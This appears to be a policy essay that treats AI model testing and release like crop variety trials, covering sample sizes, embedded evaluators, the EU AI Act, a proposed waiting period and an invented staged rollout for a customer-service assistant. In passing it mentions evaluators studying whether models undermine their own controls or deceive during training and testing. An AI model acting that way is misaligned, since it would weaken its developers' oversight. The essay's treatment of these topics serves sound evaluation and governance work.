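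The statistical guarantees in this scheme require many scored cases because they assume almost nothing about the scores. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the formula behind the guarantees, a firm needs about 15,000 cases scored by a trusted procedure to measure the difference between two versions to within 2 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. A firm that prefers a cheaper automatic judge must also estimate how far the judge's errors favour the new version. Estimating that to within 2 points takes about 60,000 cases scored by both the judge and the trusted procedure, so the firm would do better to use the trusted procedure from the start. Methods that account for how much the scores vary would usually need far fewer cases.

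### Assessors inside the laboratories

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. METR will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto publication. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors.

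The OpenAI pilots are short and cover specific questions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will study whether models try to undermine their own controls during training, testing or internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that access under the programme appears much more restricted than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

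One reason to place evaluators inside AI developers is that some harm can occur before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because it arose much earlier in development. Ordinary variety trials have no equivalent stage, because an untested wheat can do little harm outside its plot. The contained early trials of GM crops are a closer parallel.

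Assessors can advise and publish, but these agreements do not let them hold a model back. Readers may also be unable to check their reasoning. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. But much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it would be useful for a second group of analysts to examine it.

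### Testing and monitoring under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains several parts of a trial system, mainly for uses it classes as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must test it against measures and thresholds set in advance. The data must also reflect the geographical, behavioural or functional setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires, just as breeders need to test seed in the region where farmers will grow it. However, the Act sets no minimum number of test sites and does not require a comparison with the system already in use.

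A provider may also test certain high-risk systems on real people before sale. The national authority must approve the test plan, and the test may last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. In most cases participants must give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time. Staff must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These conditions protect people but can weaken the evidence somewhat, because those who consent may differ from those who refuse. Testing a system while staff can reverse its decisions also provides less evidence about what happens when nobody checks them.

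After a system is sold, the provider must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. The provider must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that does not comply with the Act. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules.

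Under the Act, an ordinary customer-service assistant is not normally high-risk. Its provider mainly has to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI, so a full trial would be voluntary.

### A waiting period for AI research

Another proposal would limit what a new model may do inside its developer's laboratory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines a law for frontier AI companies that would cover risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the overall pace of development. According to the passage on the speed limit quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, developers could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen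 the wait. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block dangerous releases and internal uses, but he rejects a general pause.

A breeder who waits for a harvest gets new data from it. A sixty-day wait for an AI model produces evidence only if somebody tests the model in that time, and the results matter only if bad ones can extend the wait. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models but expects the judgements to be contested, because risk assessment is still a young science.

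Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that 60-day waits would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and that 14-day waits would delay it by 37 days. The delay is longer than a single wait, but it falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, because research continues with the best older model. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that either is right. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly short and that developers should stop.

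Others object to who is making the proposal. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes, for its own benefit, the rules meant to restrain it. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied the term to the November plan. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but shares the worry, and does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that preceded the plan, Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn this accusation before.

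The charge is more convincing for some parts of the plan than for others. Mandatory audits, like seed tests, have fixed costs that large companies can absorb more easily than small ones. But the waiting period would mainly delay companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and could help weaker rivals catch up. Legislators could reduce the risk of capture by exempting small developers from the audits and having people with no stake in the companies set the tests. Outside inspectors and statisticians already have a similar role in British seed trials.

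### An illustrative schedule for a customer-service assistant

The illustrative schedule below applies crop-trial methods to a much more ordinary decision. Its numbers are invented, and no developer has adopted it. A company runs an AI assistant that handles 100,000 conversations a week for 200 client firms. It has a model in service and is considering two candidates. The clients are shops, utilities, telecoms companies and banks, and each type uses the assistant mainly for one kind of problem.

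| Stage | Length | What happens | What a candidate must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed test | 2 weeks | All three models answer 150 past queries of each type, with and without access to the client's records | No observed drop of more than 10 points in any of the eight contexts |
| Shadow mode | 2 weeks | The better candidate runs silently at a large bank, a small shop and a telecoms company | No more serious errors than the existing model |
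| Randomised trial | 6 weeks | 12 firms, three of each type, give each customer one of two models at random | An acceptable result for every type of use it will serve |
| Wider release | Continuing | Approved types of firm get the candidate, while 5 per cent of their customers keep the existing model | Results that stay within the withdrawal limits |

Every stage includes the existing model as the check. In the crossed test, the margin of error on a difference is about 9 points in each context, so this stage can only weed out bad failures. The test includes runs without the client's records because, in the scaffold experiments, the set-ups that changed rankings were those that changed what information reached the model.

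Shadow mode adds real queries, but engineers can use it to judge only one reply at a time. The customer answers the live assistant, so the conversation soon differs from the one the silent candidate would have had. Engineers must also prevent the candidate from issuing real refunds and record what it would have done.

In the randomised trial, the company draws the three firms of each type at random from all its clients rather than choosing the keenest. Each firm is a block, and a returning customer always gets the same model. Success means the assistant solves the problem and the customer does not come back about it within a week. Human staff take over difficult conversations from both models, which creates interference. If the candidate hands over more conversations, queues lengthen for everyone and both models look worse. The company should therefore count handovers separately.

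Suppose each firm contributes 1,000 customers per model, and the real difference between the models varies from firm to firm with a standard deviation of 3 points. The 95 per cent margin for each type of use is then about 4 points. Even unlimited customers at the same three firms would reduce it only to about 3.4. The company decides in advance that the interval must exclude a loss of 5 points or more, and gets these results:

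| Main use | Share of conversations | Existing model | Candidate | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and returns (shops) | 60% | 80% | 86% | +6 (+2 to +10) |
| Bills (utilities) | 25% | 78% | 81% | +3 (−1 to +7) |
| Technical faults (telecoms) | 10% | 70% | 71% | +1 (−3 to +5) |
| Lost cards and fraud (banks) | 5% | 84% | 76% | −8 (−12 to −4) |

The candidate is ahead by about 4 points when the results are weighted by use, and a company that looked only at this average would release it everywhere. Under the schedule, shops, utilities and telecoms companies get the candidate and banks keep the existing model. An ordinary canary with 1 per cent of the traffic would include only about 50 bank conversations a week, giving a weekly margin of error of about 11 points for banks, so engineers could easily miss the problem. The intervals in the table are slightly too narrow,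 because the company would have to estimate the spread between firms from the same 12 sites. Allowing for that would not change any of the four decisions.

The company should also set the stopping rules before the first customer takes part. For example, if the candidate reveals one customer's data to another, every site stops using it at once. If its rate of serious errors exceeds an agreed limit at one firm, that firm returns to the existing model while engineers investigate. Decisions to expand need more care, because each extra check of the data raises the chance of a false positive. With five checks at the usual 5 per cent significance level, that chance rises to about 14 per cent. The company could instead wait until the full six weeks have passed before expanding.

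After wider release, the company can check whether the candidate is still doing better by comparing it with the existing model, which some customers keep. At the telecoms firms, these customers provide about 500 conversations a week, which gives a weekly margin of about 4 points. The company could withdraw the candidate from a type of use if it fell 5 points behind in two consecutive weeks. These weekly averages could still hide a fault at one small client, so the company also needs a way for each firm to report problems. Withdrawal works only if the old model is still available, and as Lonkar points out, restoring an old configuration does not undo actions already taken. For example, somebody would still have to recover any payment refunded by mistake.

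### Ten doublings in three years

The main reason to doubt that such schedules can work is that AI models are replaced so quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's trend, in which the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would double ten times, growing about 1,000-fold, during a three-year programme like those for cereals. Few people would still want to use a model by the time the programme recommended it.

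The trend describes mainly software tasks, and progress in customer service may be slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. OpenAI's internal figures also grew more slowly from June to October 2026. Still, even if useful progress took three times as long to double, it would double more than three times in three years, so a schedule copied directly from wheat trials is too slow.

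Shorter periods address much of the objection, since the ten weeks before wider release in the example are about two thirds of one doubling time. But a trial from February to April would include no Christmas returns, and six weeks may not be long enough for customers to learn how to get what they want from the assistant. The company would have to rely on monitoring to cover both gaps, or repeat part of the trial in December.

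Trials can also overlap. Breeders release new varieties every year, although each takes several years to test, because a new set of candidates enters the programme each season. The company could likewise start the crossed test of its next candidate while the current one is in the randomised trial. Tested models would then come out more often, but each would still arrive ten weeks late. The comparisons would be less precise if one of the 12 firms had to split its customers among three or four versions.

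The company could save more time by testing only what has changed. If engineers add one tool for tracking parcels, they could rerun the parcel queries and a sample of the rest. This works worst for the most important updates, because a new underlying model can change every answer. Suppliers may not disclose every change, and a small change to one part can affect others. Reusing old test questions is also a problem if engineers have already used the results to improve the system, so Lonkar requires fresh cases for each new candidate.

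A common check lets testers compare versions that never ran together. If each version's difference from the check has a standard error of 1 point, the difference between any two versions has a standard error of about 1.4, however many versions came between them. Without a common check, testers would have to add up the differences between successive versions, and after ten steps the standard error would be about 3.2. But an old AI model used as the check may behave differently with new tools, and its supplier may withdraw it. The company would then need to run the old and new checks side by side for a while, which Lonkar calls a bridge test. Tolerances can also add up. If each new reference may be 1 point worse than the last, scores could fall 10 points over ten replacements without any version failing.

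Limiting approval to tested contexts saves the most time, because the company could release the candidate to shops without waiting for results from banks. Seed rules already allow a variety to qualify on its value in one region. But a farm stays in its region, whereas a conversation with a shop's customer may turn to banking if the customer mentions a stolen card. The software then has to detect the change and pass the conversation to the existing model or a person, and it will sometimes fail. Limited approval also works poorly for a general chatbot, because nobody can list all its uses in advance. Developers could test the most common and most dangerous uses and make no claim about the rest.

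### Who pays for delay and for error

In the example, the candidate would solve about 4,450 more problems a week at the shops, utilities and telecoms companies, so a ten-week wait would mean about 44,500 fewer solved problems, ignoring the customers who get the candidate during the trial. Immediate release everywhere would also have left about 400 more bank customers a week without a solution, or 10,400 if the company took half a year to notice. If every conversation counts equally, immediate release is much better, as removing the canary usually was when retraining was cheap.

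The schedule is worthwhile only if an unsolved report of a lost card is at least 4.3 times as bad as an unsolved ordinary query. If the fault went unnoticed for a year, the threshold would fall to 2.1 times. Both ratios are plausible, since a thief can empty an account while the customer waits, whereas a late parcel is mostly a nuisance. A company that used the assistant only for parcels would have much less reason to wait ten weeks, and could sensibly go straight from the crossed test to a canary release.

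Delay and faults also affect different people. Delay takes a little time from many customers, and the company sees the effect at once in the wages it pays staff to handle the unsolved queries. A fault at the banks badly harms a few customers, some of whom the company may never hear about. Left to itself, a company will therefore tend to account for the harm from delay more fully than the harm from faults.

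Legal liability can shift some of that cost back. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system, and that strict EU liability rules start on 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove under these rules that the producer was careless. The rules cover only injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not help a customer who lost only money because the assistant failed to block a card. That customer would have to rely on other laws or a contract. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei, who wants to keep existing liability and add regulation, arguing that neither is enough alone.

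For frontier models, delay and error can both do far more harm. Amodei's September essay mentions a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and slower AI research could mean more such deaths. An error could harm people who never used the model, and a developer that goes bankrupt cannot compensate them. The case for testing before release, instead of relying on damages afterwards, is therefore strongest for models whose failures could be widespread and irreversible.
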